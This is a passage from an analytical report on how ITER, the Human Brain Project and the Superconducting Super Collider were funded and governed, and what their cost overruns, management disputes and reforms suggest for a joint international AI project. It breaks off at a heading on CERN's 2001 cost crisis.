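Europe, as host, pays 45.46% of the construction cost and the other six members pay 9.09% each, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014). Members pay mostly with finished components instead of cash. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), each member works through a "domestic agency", which hires manufacturers and sends their products to France. Members also contribute some cash and can lend staff to the ITER Organization, the central body that specifies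 the design, assembles the parts and will run the reactor.

ITER's director-general has to ensure the quality of components that the members' agencies have ordered and paid for. Robert Iotti, who chaired the members' governing council in 2014, told Congress that the agencies had all the funds and that the director-general had no direct control over the money or the agencies (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Fusion*, 2014). If the central organization and an agency disagreed, they typically needed unanimity, or at least consensus, to settle the matter, and the project lost time and money while they looked for it. Under the ITER agreement, the director-general also needs the consent of the members concerned to give a slow supplier's work to someone else.

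Members also divided up individual systems because, Science (2014) reported, they all wanted experience that might be valuable in a future fusion industry. Factories in six nations made the superconducting cable for the magnets, and Europe and Korea each built part of the vacuum vessel.

Every member depended on the others' progress. The United States, for instance, had to deliver five drain tanks, each holding about 60,000 gallons, before builders in France could pour the next floor over them. More than seven years after the project began, the US Department of Energy still couldn't set a baseline for its own share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable.

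The design was also less mature than the members had assumed. The 2006 agreement refers to a "detailed, complete and fully integrated engineering design". A design review the next year changed the requirements for American components, and in February 2014 the designs for those components were only about 52% complete, according to GAO. Better estimates of hardware costs added about $770 million to the American bill after 2008. A single company building ITER with its own money would have faced much of this increase too.

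### What happened to the vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel, the steel ring at the centre of the tokamak, comes in nine sectors that workers have to weld together on site. The members originally assigned seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea, which later took over two of Europe's.

Bernard Bigot described the drawbacks of this split in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion* in 2015, the year he became director-general. The two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and allowed different margins of error. Each had to validate its own processes, for example by building mock-ups, so the members paid for similar work twice. Changing one component also affected others, which led to long negotiations between the ITER Organization, the members and their suppliers. Bigot thought these negotiations had already cost tens of millions of euros.

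The worst trouble came during assembly. Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, workers fit it with two D-shaped magnets and a thermal shield that keeps heat away from the extremely cold magnets. The resulting module weighs about 1,200 tonnes. Workers lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022 but had to lift it out and take it apart in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs*.

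The module had two faults. The edges of its vessel sector were further out of shape than the specification allowed, so the custom-made automatic welding tools could not work properly along the joint. Two other sectors already on site had the same problem. Corrosion had also cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields. According to the ITER Organization's *Machine assembly*, managers had considered repairing the vessel sector inside the pit, despite the cramped space and the risk of contamination. But workers could reach the faulty pipes only by dismantling the module, so they removed it from the pit.

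Repairing the vessel meant filling in the hollows along the edge and shaving off the bumps. This was simple in principle, but the ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel repair* points out that a sector has a complicated shape and weighs about 440 tonnes, comparable to a jumbo jet. The finished vessel will also be the reactor's first nuclear safety barrier, so any work on it must follow strict rules, and the French regulator was withholding permission to weld the sectors together. Engineers developed a portable milling machine for the job. The pipes were beyond repair, so workers had to replace them all.

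Assembly restarted in September 2024, more than two years after the first module went into the pit. By mid-2025 workers had repaired four sectors and five thermal shields, according to *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025).

ITER's structure made the three misshapen sectors harder to reject, but it may not have caused the defects. All three sectors came from Korea, so the defects did not result from a mismatch between Korean and European methods. A single buyer with an ordinary contract might also have received bad parts, but could have withheld payment or hired another firm. ITER's director-general had no contract with the manufacturer, and the member responsible for the sectors had a seat on the council that supervised him. Refusing a sector would also have delayed other members' work, since the magnets that fit around it came from Europe and Japan.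 These conditions would have made it tempting to accept a doubtful part and hope to correct it later, although it is unclear from the public evidence how much this influenced the decision to go ahead.

The vessel's faults don't explain the whole delay. Project leaders had warned in 2020 that ITER would miss its 2025 start date, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*. That was two years before the first module went into the pit. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted the project, so nobody can say precisely how many years of delay the faults caused.

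### The 2013 management assessment

The members had known for years that their arrangement worked badly. The 2006 agreement requires an independent review of ITER's management every two years. The council chooses the assessor and sets the review's scope. The assessor has full access to the organisation's staff, books and records, but reports only to the council.

The council chose a firm led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for the 2013 review. Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy US energy secretary, assisted him, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). All three were American, which is a little awkward for a review of a seven-member project, but a team from India had raised many of the same issues in 2011.

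Madia's team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It called ITER's leadership weak and said it lacked urgency. Science reported several other findings:

- Political considerations often swayed votes on the council, which acted only when its members were unanimous. This had a devastating effect on cost and schedule.
- The central organisation had too many managers, and removing one entire layer of them would have improved decisions.
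- The nationalities of the staff had to reflect the members' shares of the funding, which made the management less efficient.

Relations between the centre and the agencies were often hostile. When they disagreed, some agencies put pressure on the director-general through their governments' delegates to the council. Iotti considered this antagonism one of the project's biggest problems. Disputes over the design had stopped work on the reactor's foundations for eight months from June 2013.

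ITER's central organisation was weak, and so was Fusion for Energy, the European agency responsible for almost half of the project. An Ernst & Young report for the European Parliament found that the agency "was not fit for operation" when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013).

The council restricted Madia's report to a small group of senior managers and council members. Iotti told *Science* that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might otherwise have concluded that the project was a major failure. But someone soon leaked the executive summary to the *New Yorker*, which published it online at about the same time as "A Star in a Bottle" (Khatchadourian, 2014), a long feature on the project.

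*ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014), from the ITER Organization, records that the council met in special session on 13 February 2014 and approved reforms in response to every recommendation. The New Yorker's feature is dated 24 February, so the dates don't suggest that the leak forced the members to act. Publicity may still have made the promises harder to abandon, as may a threat from Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reported that she was considering cutting the entire $150 million request for the following year.

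Some changes were quick. The council began approving all uncontroversial business in a single package, after spending days on trivial matters in the past. In July 2014 Iotti told Congress that ITER was meeting all the milestones in its annual plan, up from about half before. His claim covered only a few months of results, and he chaired the council that had promised to improve them.

### Did the 2015 reforms work?

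In March 2015 the council appointed Bigot, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, as director-general and endorsed an action plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. The reforms gave him more authority over technical decisions. He also got a reserve fund to pay for design changes, so that the agencies would have less reason to resist them over cost. A new Executive Project Board brought him together with the heads of the agencies, who could now settle disputes directly instead of sending them to the council.

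All of these measures addressed real failings. None of them altered the basic bargain, in which each member paid its own manufacturers.

Bigot's team then wrote a more realistic schedule, and the council asked independent experts to check it. *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (Clery, 2016) reports that the experts supported the schedule but not the cost estimate. The council approved new dates in November 2016, and within four years the project's leaders were saying that they could not meet the first one. The reforms probably made decisions faster, but they didn't produce a schedule that ITER could keep, and the reformed organisation still lowered a faulty module into the pit.

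ITER has performed much better recently. Pietro Barabaschi, who had run Europe's agency, succeeded Bigot in 2022. He reorganised the ITER Organization again, revised major contracts and had the damaged parts repaired. For 2024 and 2025, Barabaschi reports a schedule performance index of 1.0, meaning the project completed as much work as it had planned, and a cost performance index of 1.1, meaning each euro spent bought about 10% more work than budgeted.

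The director-general is reporting on his own organisation's progress against a plan it had only just written, but the installation of the modules is easier to check. Workers installed the sixth of the nine almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The seventh followed on 25–26 November 2026, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives spring or the second quarter of 2027 for installing the last two.

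Members still contribute mostly in kind, so this recovery is evidence that in-kind projects can run well with mature designs and good management. The project took almost twenty years to reach this point, and most of the difficult parts have now arrived, which leaves less to negotiate over.

### Four sets of dates

The table shows how ITER's official plan has changed. "Full fusion operation" means running on deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that a power plant would use.

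| Plan | First operation | Full fusion operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement signed, November 2006 | 2016 | — | About €5 billion for construction |
| Baseline approved in July 2010, as it stood in April 2014 | 2020 | 2027 | No official total; at least €16 billion according to Science |
| Baseline approved in November 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 | No agreed total; often quoted as about €20 billion |
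| Baseline submitted in June 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more than before |

The last two rows make the latest delay look worse than it is. In the 2016 plan, first operation meant a brief test at low power, after which workers would have spent years installing the rest of the equipment. The 2024 plan drops that test and starts with a longer research programme on a more complete machine. So first operation slipped by about nine years, but full fusion operation slipped by only four. Researchers will still have to wait until the mid-2030s for any results.

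The members have not fully committed to the 2024 plan. By October 2025 the council had signalled overall approval of the schedule and approved spending through 2028, but the members' governments still had to approve that spending. Europe delivered its last vessel sector in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

### Why is there no agreed total cost?

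No single member pays ITER's total cost, so no one has to calculate it. Each member agrees to supply certain components, and their cost is that member's responsibility. The project records contributions in "ITER units of account", a virtual currency for comparing the members' shares. If a Japanese magnet costs twice as much as planned, Japan pays the difference, but its share in ITER's accounts doesn't double.

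The original figure of about $5 billion was a way to divide the work fairly, as GAO explains, rather than a budget in the usual sense. It wasn't comparable to the estimates the US Department of Energy makes for its own construction projects. The American share of it would have been about $455 million, but the department's preliminary estimate for that share was already $1.12 billion, two and a half times as much. Part of the gap is inflation, since the $5 billion was in 2002 prices.

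By 2014 the department's estimates for the American share ranged from $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion, mainly because officials made different allowances for delays and other risks. Dividing these by the 9.09% share would imply a total of $43–72 billion for the whole project. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 EU auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, and the same calculation gives a total of about €57 billion.

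These totals are not reliable. Wages and prices differ between countries, the estimates come from different years, and they may not cover the same phases of the project. The totals are still a reason to doubt the much lower figures people usually quote. ITER also fits awkwardly into statistics on cost overruns because it has no single estimate or bill. A parliament can find out what its own country is spending, but it has no good way to tell whether the whole project is worth the money.

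### The case for paying in kind

A central organisation with cash could have ordered all nine vessel sectors from one manufacturer. The members chose a less efficient arrangement because they wanted more than a working reactor.

One of their aims was to gain industrial knowledge, and the magnets suggest that they did. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin wire that ITER's most powerful magnets need. Nine suppliers working for six of the domestic agencies raised that to as much as 100 tonnes a year and delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, Barabaschi reports. Companies in several countries now know how to make the wire. The American ITER office had invested in two wire manufacturers, and one of them later won more than $50 million of work from Europe.

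In-kind work also helped the partners agree on a site. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and without a deal like the one they reached, ITER might not have had a site. According to a 2006 European Commission document, Europe promised Japanese suppliers some of its own in-kind work, equivalent to about 10% of construction costs, and agreed to support a Japanese director-general.

The other argument is that parliaments would not have sent billions in cash to a laboratory in France. Ned Sauthoff, who ran the American ITER office, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that his office had spent money in 40 states. Politicians find such spending easier to defend than a transfer abroad. The argument is plausible but impossible to test, because nobody asked the same parliaments to fund a cash version of ITER.

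But in-kind payment did not protect the project from national budget disputes. The US government planned to limit its contribution to $225 million a year. Sauthoff said that spending faster could cut the cost of the American share from $3.9 billion to about $3.4 billion, since much of the hardware didn't depend on the international schedule. Under an in-kind system, a budget cut in one country can leave the site in France without a component, and the other members can't easily make up for that with money.

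The same dependence makes it hard to remove a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia keeps its role in ITER, even though Europe has cut most ties with it since 2022. Russia has built one of the large ring magnets and is supplying parts for the heating system and the floor of the vessel.

### What in-kind payment would mean for AI

Governments could contribute to a joint AI project in much the same way. One might provide a data centre and its electricity, another chips, and others datasets or engineers on secondment. EFAI will work partly like this, with time on public computers as well as money.

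The risk depends on how easily the project could replace each contribution. Computing time carries little more risk than cash, since researchers can usually rent it elsewhere. A flawed dataset would cause more trouble, especially if nobody noticed the flaw until after training, but the developers could remove it and train again at some cost. Seconding staff could recreate one of ITER's milder problems if governments treated senior posts as belonging to their countries.

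In an AGI project, chips could cause the trouble most like ITER's. A government that joined partly to build up its own chip industry would want the project to use its chips, just as ITER's members wanted orders for their own factories. Engineers would then have to adapt the training software to several kinds of chips and make them work together during large runs. If one member's chips were slow or unreliable, the project's director would have to raise the problem with a government that was also one of his or her employers.

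A joint AI project could recover from a bad contribution much faster than ITER did. ITER's parts are unique and can take years to make, whereas AI developers can buy standard chips from commercial suppliers, at least when supplies and export rules allow. But the central organisation would need the authority to reject bad contributions and enough cash of its own to buy replacements.

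## What went wrong at the Human Brain Project, and did reorganising it work?

The Human Brain Project, a European research programme, set out in 2013 to simulate the human brain on a computer and ended ten years later without having done so. ITER's director-general struggled because he had too little control over money and suppliers, whereas the problem at the Human Brain Project was that three scientists held most of the power. Within a year of the launch, hundreds of other neuroscientists were threatening a boycott.

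The Human Brain Project was more like a joint AI project than ITER is. It produced software, data and computing services instead of a machine, and its plan depended heavily on one scientist's untested idea.

### What did the project promise?

That scientist was Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). From 2005 he led the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a column of about 100,000 neurons in a rat's brain. In a 2009 TED talk he proposed to simulate all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, 860,000 times as many, and told the audience "We can do it within 10 years". He also suggested that the model might be conscious, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. Elsewhere he promised that it would lead to new drugs and faster computers.

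Many neuroscientists were sceptical, arguing that a copy of the brain's circuits would explain little about memory or emotion, just as an atom-by-atom copy of a computer would explain little about its software. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, added that nobody had a detailed map of the connections between neurons to guide such a simulation, or biological hypotheses for it to test.

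The official goal was more cautious. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, the project aimed to understand the brain and its diseases and "ultimately to emulate its computational capabilities". In the first phase it only had to build early versions of six computing platforms, for uses such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics. People have since judged the project against different promises, depending on whether they went by the TED talk or the grant agreement.

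In January 2013 the European Commission chose the project as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year programmes that it hoped would help European industry catch up in new technologies. A jury of 25 experts, at least one of them a neuroscientist and the rest from other fields, picked the winners from six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting version of the plan, and everyone, including the scientists, would repeat the bigger promise.

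A jury that rewards the most ambitious plan will tend to choose a team that has overestimated what it can do, just as funders who pick the cheapest bid tend to get an underestimate. *Scientific American*'s *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted it would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

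### How much did it cost?

Only part of the €1 billion headline budget was a firm prospect. According to Frégnac and Laurent, the European Commission would pay about €430 million for a core project. Most of the rest was to come from "partnering projects", for which scientists had to find their own money, mainly from national and regional agencies.

Scientific American reported in 2023 that the project had received €607 million in total, €406 million of it from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an official review by Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), counts the whole €607 million as EU funding, but the €406 million figure fits the project's own plans better. In slides for its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) listed EU grants of €54, €89, €88 and €150 million for the four phases that eventually went ahead. A separate EU award of €25 million for supercomputing brings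 the total to €406 million. That leaves about €200 million from partners, two-fifths of the €500 million that the slides had assigned to them.

The project therefore cost 39% less than its headline budget, but it never delivered the simulation.

### The revolt of 2014

In spring 2014 the project's leaders published plans for a second phase, which would be much larger than the first. They had dropped cognitive and systems neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and perception. The 18 lead scientists in that part of the project, including its director, resigned. Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the leaders had also eliminated research on non-human primates and limited experiments mainly to human brain imaging and atlases. They thought the remaining project looked like a costly expansion of Blue Brain.

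On 7 July more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They criticised the project's narrow approach and its governance, and asked for a transparent review before the Commission renewed the funding. If the review could not meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers. If the Commission refused, they said they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to either. The letter had more than 700 signatures by 24 July and eventually over 800.

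The boycott was a serious threat because the project needed partners for about half its budget and for their data. Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave the planned databases empty.

The first responses were mild. The project's members said they were "saddened" and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. Science|Business' *Human brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission was confident an evaluation already under way would address the concerns. According to Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, the project's boards proposed that the leaders of the 13 subprojects elect the executive committee, for terms of up to three years, and the chair, who could not be a subproject leader. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who helped organise the letter,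 thought this inadequate because the project would still not represent neuroscientists in general.

That autumn the board of directors got a new president, Philippe Gillet, and agreed to mediation. Wolfgang Marquardt, who ran the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, chaired a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. Some of them were close to the dispute. Peter Dayan of University College London had signed the letter, and Marquardt's centre was a partner in the project.

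On 26 February 2015, less than eight months after the letter, the directors voted to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). In March the mediators published a 53-page report that agreed with the critics on almost every point, and 25 of the 27 mediators supported it. They called the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about simulating the whole brain and improving health, according to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015). They fully backed its work on data and computing tools, so they were not asking the Commission to close it.

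The Commission's own reviewers reported in the same month. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summed up their message as reform or die. But in its slides for funders that September, the Human Brain Project called the review positive and said the project was good and had met many of its first-year goals. Although the reviewers may well have praised the early work, a funder who relied on the slides would have had little idea how serious their criticism was.

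### Who controlled the money?

The executive committee consisted of Markram, Richard Frackowiak and Karlheinz Meier. Two of them were on the faculty of EPFL, which coordinated the project. According to the mediators, the three controlled the board of directors, which divided the money among 112 institutions. Markram and several other directors led projects that received some of the money.

Markram's own roles overlapped even more. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* reported that the mediators found he belonged to every body that made or carried out the project's decisions, and that he appointed members of the management team. He also sat on all the boards that were supposed to advise him.

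The three leaders could narrow the project towards the research they believed in without independent approval, and in 2014 they used that power to cut a whole field. This doesn't mean that anyone profited personally. Scientists who put together a research consortium usually run part of it, and they often know the subject best.

The Commission had allowed this arrangement. Frégnac and Laurent pointed out that even public grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with strict oversight. They asked why the Commission had given almost all the power over a project this size to one university and three researchers. Andreas Herz, a neuroscientist on the mediation committee, thought the EU's decision-making was the real problem. According to Scientific American, the Commission began to mention governance problems only after the open letter.

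The graphene flagship started under the same Commission rules and caused little controversy. Frégnac and Laurent credited this to its executive board, which included the leaders of all its subprojects. That arrangement spreads power but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since the board members still receive money from the budget they are dividing. The graphene project also had the easier task of commercialising a known material rather than working out how the brain functions.

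A better comparison is the BRAIN Initiative, which the United States announced in April 2013. American neuroscientists also worried that the money would go to vague and perhaps unattainable goals. The National Institute of Mental Health put the programme on hold, appointed 15 leading brain researchers and had scientists define its aims over a year of public workshops. Research teams then competed for grants. The Commission could have done something similar before it signed the first grant agreement, when changing the plan would have been much easier.

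### What did the reorganisation change?

Pipa and colleagues conclude that the project "responded in full" to the mediators' scientific recommendations. The table shows that this is too generous, and also covers the mediators' main recommendations on governance.

| Recommendation | What happened | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the power of a few leaders | A 22-member board replaced the executive committee in 2015 | Yes |
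| Give management to an independent organisation | The legal change began in October 2015, but EPFL was still the coordinator in August 2018 | Late |
| Restore cognitive and systems neuroscience | The board voted to do so in March 2015 | Yes |
| Open part of the budget to outsiders | Four new projects won about 10% of the next phase's core funding | Yes |
| Set fewer, achievable goals | Researchers started with four brain functions, such as memory and sleep, but the later work was still scattered | Partly |
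| Describe the mission accurately | The goal of a working brain simulation was still in the September 2015 slides, but not among the final phase's objectives | Late |

The board acted fastest on changes it could make by vote. It also set up a working group on governance that included directors from CERN and the European Space Agency. The group's plan put a Stakeholder Board at the top, moved scientific leadership to a separate board, and added outside advisers and an audit committee. Ebell said every research group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for funding every two years.

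But a larger board didn't immediately produce a clearer plan. Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (2015) reported that in September 2015 Mainen and Dayan were still waiting to see whether the new board would adopt the scientific recommendations. The Commission signed a new agreement on 30 October that guaranteed further funding. Scientific American's *Troubled Billion-Euro Brain Project Secures Another 3 Years' Funding* reported that some important neuroscientists from the first phase still stayed out of the next one.

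The legal change was slower. According to Energy Daily, the mediators wanted an organisation created to run the project, so that no single university would be in charge. Ebell resigned in August 2018 after a change of leadership at EPFL and disagreements over governance and strategy, as BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018) recounts. EPFL was still the coordinating institution then, more than three years after the mediators' report. EBRAINS, a digital research service launched in 2019, gave the project's tools a permanent home. By 2023 Paweł Świeboda was running both EBRAINS and what remained of the Human Brain Project.

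Markram, the founder, had lost his executive position by 2015, and the project's management had ordered him not to speak to the press. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, was scientific director from 2016 until the project ended, which gave the research more continuity than the administration had. Removing Markram allowed other people to change the project's goal, but the disputes over who should run it continued.

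### What did the project deliver?

The project's main result is EBRAINS, which gives researchers brain atlases, data, simulation software and access to supercomputers. By September 2023 it had about 160 tools and 8,475 users from around 1,500 institutions, according to Pipa and colleagues. The most popular tools include a three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, which Amunts compares to Google Maps. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application to keep EBRAINS running, but it later granted €38 million for 2024–2026. This suggests that the Commission considered the service worth saving and that EBRAINS still depended on public grants.

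CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's last phase, reports that 60 European hospitals have installed its platform for sharing medical data, but Pipa and colleagues found that use of the platform "has remained limited". They thought later platforms, which started smaller and served specific projects, seemed to work better.

The project never simulated a whole human brain at the level of individual cells. One of its most detailed models covers part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and contains about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in the brain. Researchers did build models of whole brains, but these represent the average activity of large groups of neurons, which takes far less computing power. Doctors in France have tested whether personalised versions can help surgeons find the source of seizures, in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients.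 In mid-2024 Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results. If the trial succeeds, the project will have produced a useful medical tool that was not part of Markram's original plan.

Supporters therefore have a reasonable case. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarises the ten-year assessment as strongly positive, and Amunts says the project achieved its aim of changing how neuroscientists work. Pipa and colleagues, judging progress in modelling, consider brain simulation probably one of the project's most successful areas, and on that measure they may be right. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative and had no obvious stake in praising EBRAINS, also called it a valuable tool.

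The critics wanted a discovery that justified the project's size. Yves Frégnac, who had become a member again by 2023, said "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who had left after signing the letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one. Even Pipa and colleagues, who wrote their assessment for the Commission, found research with no clear connection to the project's goals, including studies of personality traits and kidney disease. They also described the work on brain-inspired AI as "quite fragmented" and found few of its results on EBRAINS.

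Markram denies that the controversy proves him wrong. "When science charts a new course, controversy naturally follows," he said in 2023. He attributes the 2014 cuts to a dispute over how to divide the money, and thinks some neuroscientists were not ready to unite behind a single vision. He has a point about the money, since many of the critics did the kind of research they wanted the Commission to fund. Large-scale data and computing were also part of his plan from the start, so EBRAINS owes him more than his critics tend to admit. But his defence doesn't address the mediators' complaint about governance, since he should not have been on both sides of the funding decisions even if his vision had been correct.

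The reorganisation worked in important respects. It separated control of the project from one founder's research, brought excluded scientists back and redirected the project towards goals it could achieve. It was much less successful at getting hundreds of researchers to work on the same few problems. No reorganisation could have made the original goal achievable by 2023, because the necessary data and theory did not exist. Nobody can know whether the money would have achieved more as ordinary grants, the fallback proposed in the open letter.

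### Could this happen to an AI project?

Frackowiak defended the Human Brain Project as "a CERN for the brain". Frégnac and Laurent objected that CERN's members share large instruments to collect data and test carefully constructed hypotheses, whereas the brain project had been organised around a simulation. Governments funding a "CERN for AI" might likewise think they were paying for a shared facility when they were backing one researcher's theory of how to build AGI.

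A joint AI project would probably want a famous researcher at its head, because a strong vision helps to win funding. If that person also allocated the computing time, one technical approach could become the whole project's goal without the members ever choosing it. Safety research and rival approaches could then easily be cut, as cognitive neuroscience was in 2014. Someone has to decide between approaches, and concentrating on one can pay off, but committing to it for ten years is especially risky in a field that changes quickly. The Human Brain Project's original proposal did not mention AI, according to Pipa and colleagues, although it included brain-inspired computing and robots.

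Outside criticism was not enough to correct the Human Brain Project. Neuroscientists had objected to the plan before the launch, and many laboratories had declined to join. According to the open letter, their absence had made the project even narrower, presumably because the people who remained were more likely to agree with Markram. The critics succeeded when they refused to take part, together and in public, while the project still needed their data and their help raising money. They were able to refuse because they had other jobs and other funding.

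Researchers would have similar leverage over a project like EFAI, since they could work for a company or a university instead. They would have very little over a sole legal developer such as MAGIC, because anyone who refused to take part would have to give up research on advanced AI. Secrecy would reduce their leverage further. Frégnac and Laurent could criticise the Human Brain Project's plans in *Nature*, but outside scientists might never see a secure AI laboratory's plans. A funder can listen to critics without facing a boycott, as the National Institute of Mental Health did. If the funders won't listen, outside researchers can force a change only if the project needs something from them that they can withhold without too much harm to themselves.

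## Why did CERN survive its cost crisis when the Superconducting Super Collider was cancelled?

In October 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas that was about one-fifth complete and had cost about $2 billion. Eight years later CERN revealed that its own accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), would cost about a third more than planned. CERN's member governments were angry but kept paying, and in 2012 physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson, one of the particles the Super Collider's designers had hoped to find.

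The Super Collider and the LHC had the same basic design, in which magnets steer two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring until they collide, and physicists study the debris. The Super Collider's ring would have been 87 km around, more than three times the size of the LHC's. The projects differed in too many ways to serve as a good natural experiment in how to fund big science, but some of the differences help explain why only the LHC was completed.

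### The Super Collider's rising price

The US Department of Energy raised its cost estimate for the Super Collider in 1991, and congressional auditors then concluded that even the new figure was too low. The table is based on testimony by a GAO official, Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*.

| Date of estimate | Total cost | Planned completion |
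|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | 1996 |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | 1999 |
| Mid-1993 | More than $11 billion | End of 2002 |

These amounts include expected inflation, so the real increase was somewhat smaller. About $1.2 billion of the last rise was for costs the department had left out of the 1991 figure because it expected the money to come from other budgets, from Texas or from abroad. At least another $1.6 billion came from the Clinton administration's plan to spread construction over three more years, which lowered annual spending but raised the total cost.

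It might also have made the project impossible to finish. The collider's laboratory calculated that with $550 million a year from the federal government, overheads and inflation would eventually consume most of the money. The administration proposed $551 million for 1995 and only slightly more for each of the next two years, on the assumption that a later Congress would pay much more. Energy Department officials replied that managers could rearrange the work to suit a smaller budget, up to a point.

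The 1991 budget also relied on $1.7 billion from foreign governments, about a fifth of the total. The department hoped for $1,355 million from Japan alone, according to the American Institute of Physics. By the end of 1992 it had obtained $15 million. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to Super Collider* explains that part of this sum was discounts. The department bought work from some foreign laboratories for about half the American price and counted the difference as a contribution. Talks with South Korea had stalled because the department wouldn't guarantee Korean firms a chance to bid for the magnets. In January 1993 the department told Congress it was confident of only $400 million by 1999.

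### Who was in charge in Texas?

The Super Collider's main contractor was Universities Research Association (URA), a non-profit group of 79 universities. Its physicists knew how to build accelerators, but they had never run a project this large, and the Energy Department wanted them to use the methods of a defence contractor. In late 1990 the energy secretary, James Watkins, had Edward Siskin installed in the management to take control from the physicists, according to the historian Riordan (2016), who draws on *Tunnel Visions*, his book with Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb. Many of the engineers came from the weapons industry, which was shrinking as the Cold War ended. They and the physicists disagreed about how to develop magnets, manage large contracts and, above all, track costs.

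URA's contract required a system that compared the money spent with the work completed. Suppose the plan is to dig 10,000 feet of tunnel in a month for $10 million, and the crew digs 7,000 feet for $8 million. The plan budgeted $7 million for that much tunnel, so the project is $3 million worth of work behind schedule and $1 million over budget. A manager who looked only at spending might think the month had gone well, because the crew spent $2 million less than planned.

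URA gave this system low priority and began training its managers to use it only in May 1992, more than three years after winning the contract. It delivered the first complete report in January 1993, with a warning that the numbers were inaccurate and nobody should use them for analysis. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) describes the consequences. URA's books showed a net saving of $2.1 million, but they would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million if URA had promptly recorded the cost increases it knew about. The main construction contractor was 51% over budget on the work it had done. If that trend had continued, the contract would have exceeded its $1.25 billion baseline by $630 million.

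The Energy Department objected that it was too early to extrapolate, a fair point about a project with most of its construction still ahead. But staff from the department and URA also sat in on GAO's interviews with employees, who may not have spoken freely as a result. By Riordan's account, Siskin and a new project manager, John Rees, eventually got the system running and the project under better control. By then, many in Congress had concluded that nobody was in charge.

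### The votes in Congress

The House of Representatives voted 331–92 in 1989 to start construction of the collider. In June 1992 it voted to cancel the project, but the Senate rescued it. Three months later the House approved a bill with $517 million for the collider (AIP, *House Passes SSC Funding Bill*, 1992). The Department of Energy had asked for $650 million.

In June 1993 the House voted 280–150 to cancel the Super Collider. The Senate again supported the project, by 57–42, according to Voteview (1993), a database of congressional votes. In October the House voted 282–143 to stand by the cancellation, and the Senate accepted it. Crews had dug 11 of the 54 miles of tunnel, and the bill set aside $640 million to begin the shutdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*.

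The House could stop funding the Super Collider every year, and by 1993 most of its members wanted to. This is why a prediction GAO made in April 1992 failed. *Federal Research* warned that as the investment grew, Congress would become more likely to keep paying even if costs rose and other countries didn't help, which is usually a sensible prediction about big projects.

### CERN's crisis of 2001

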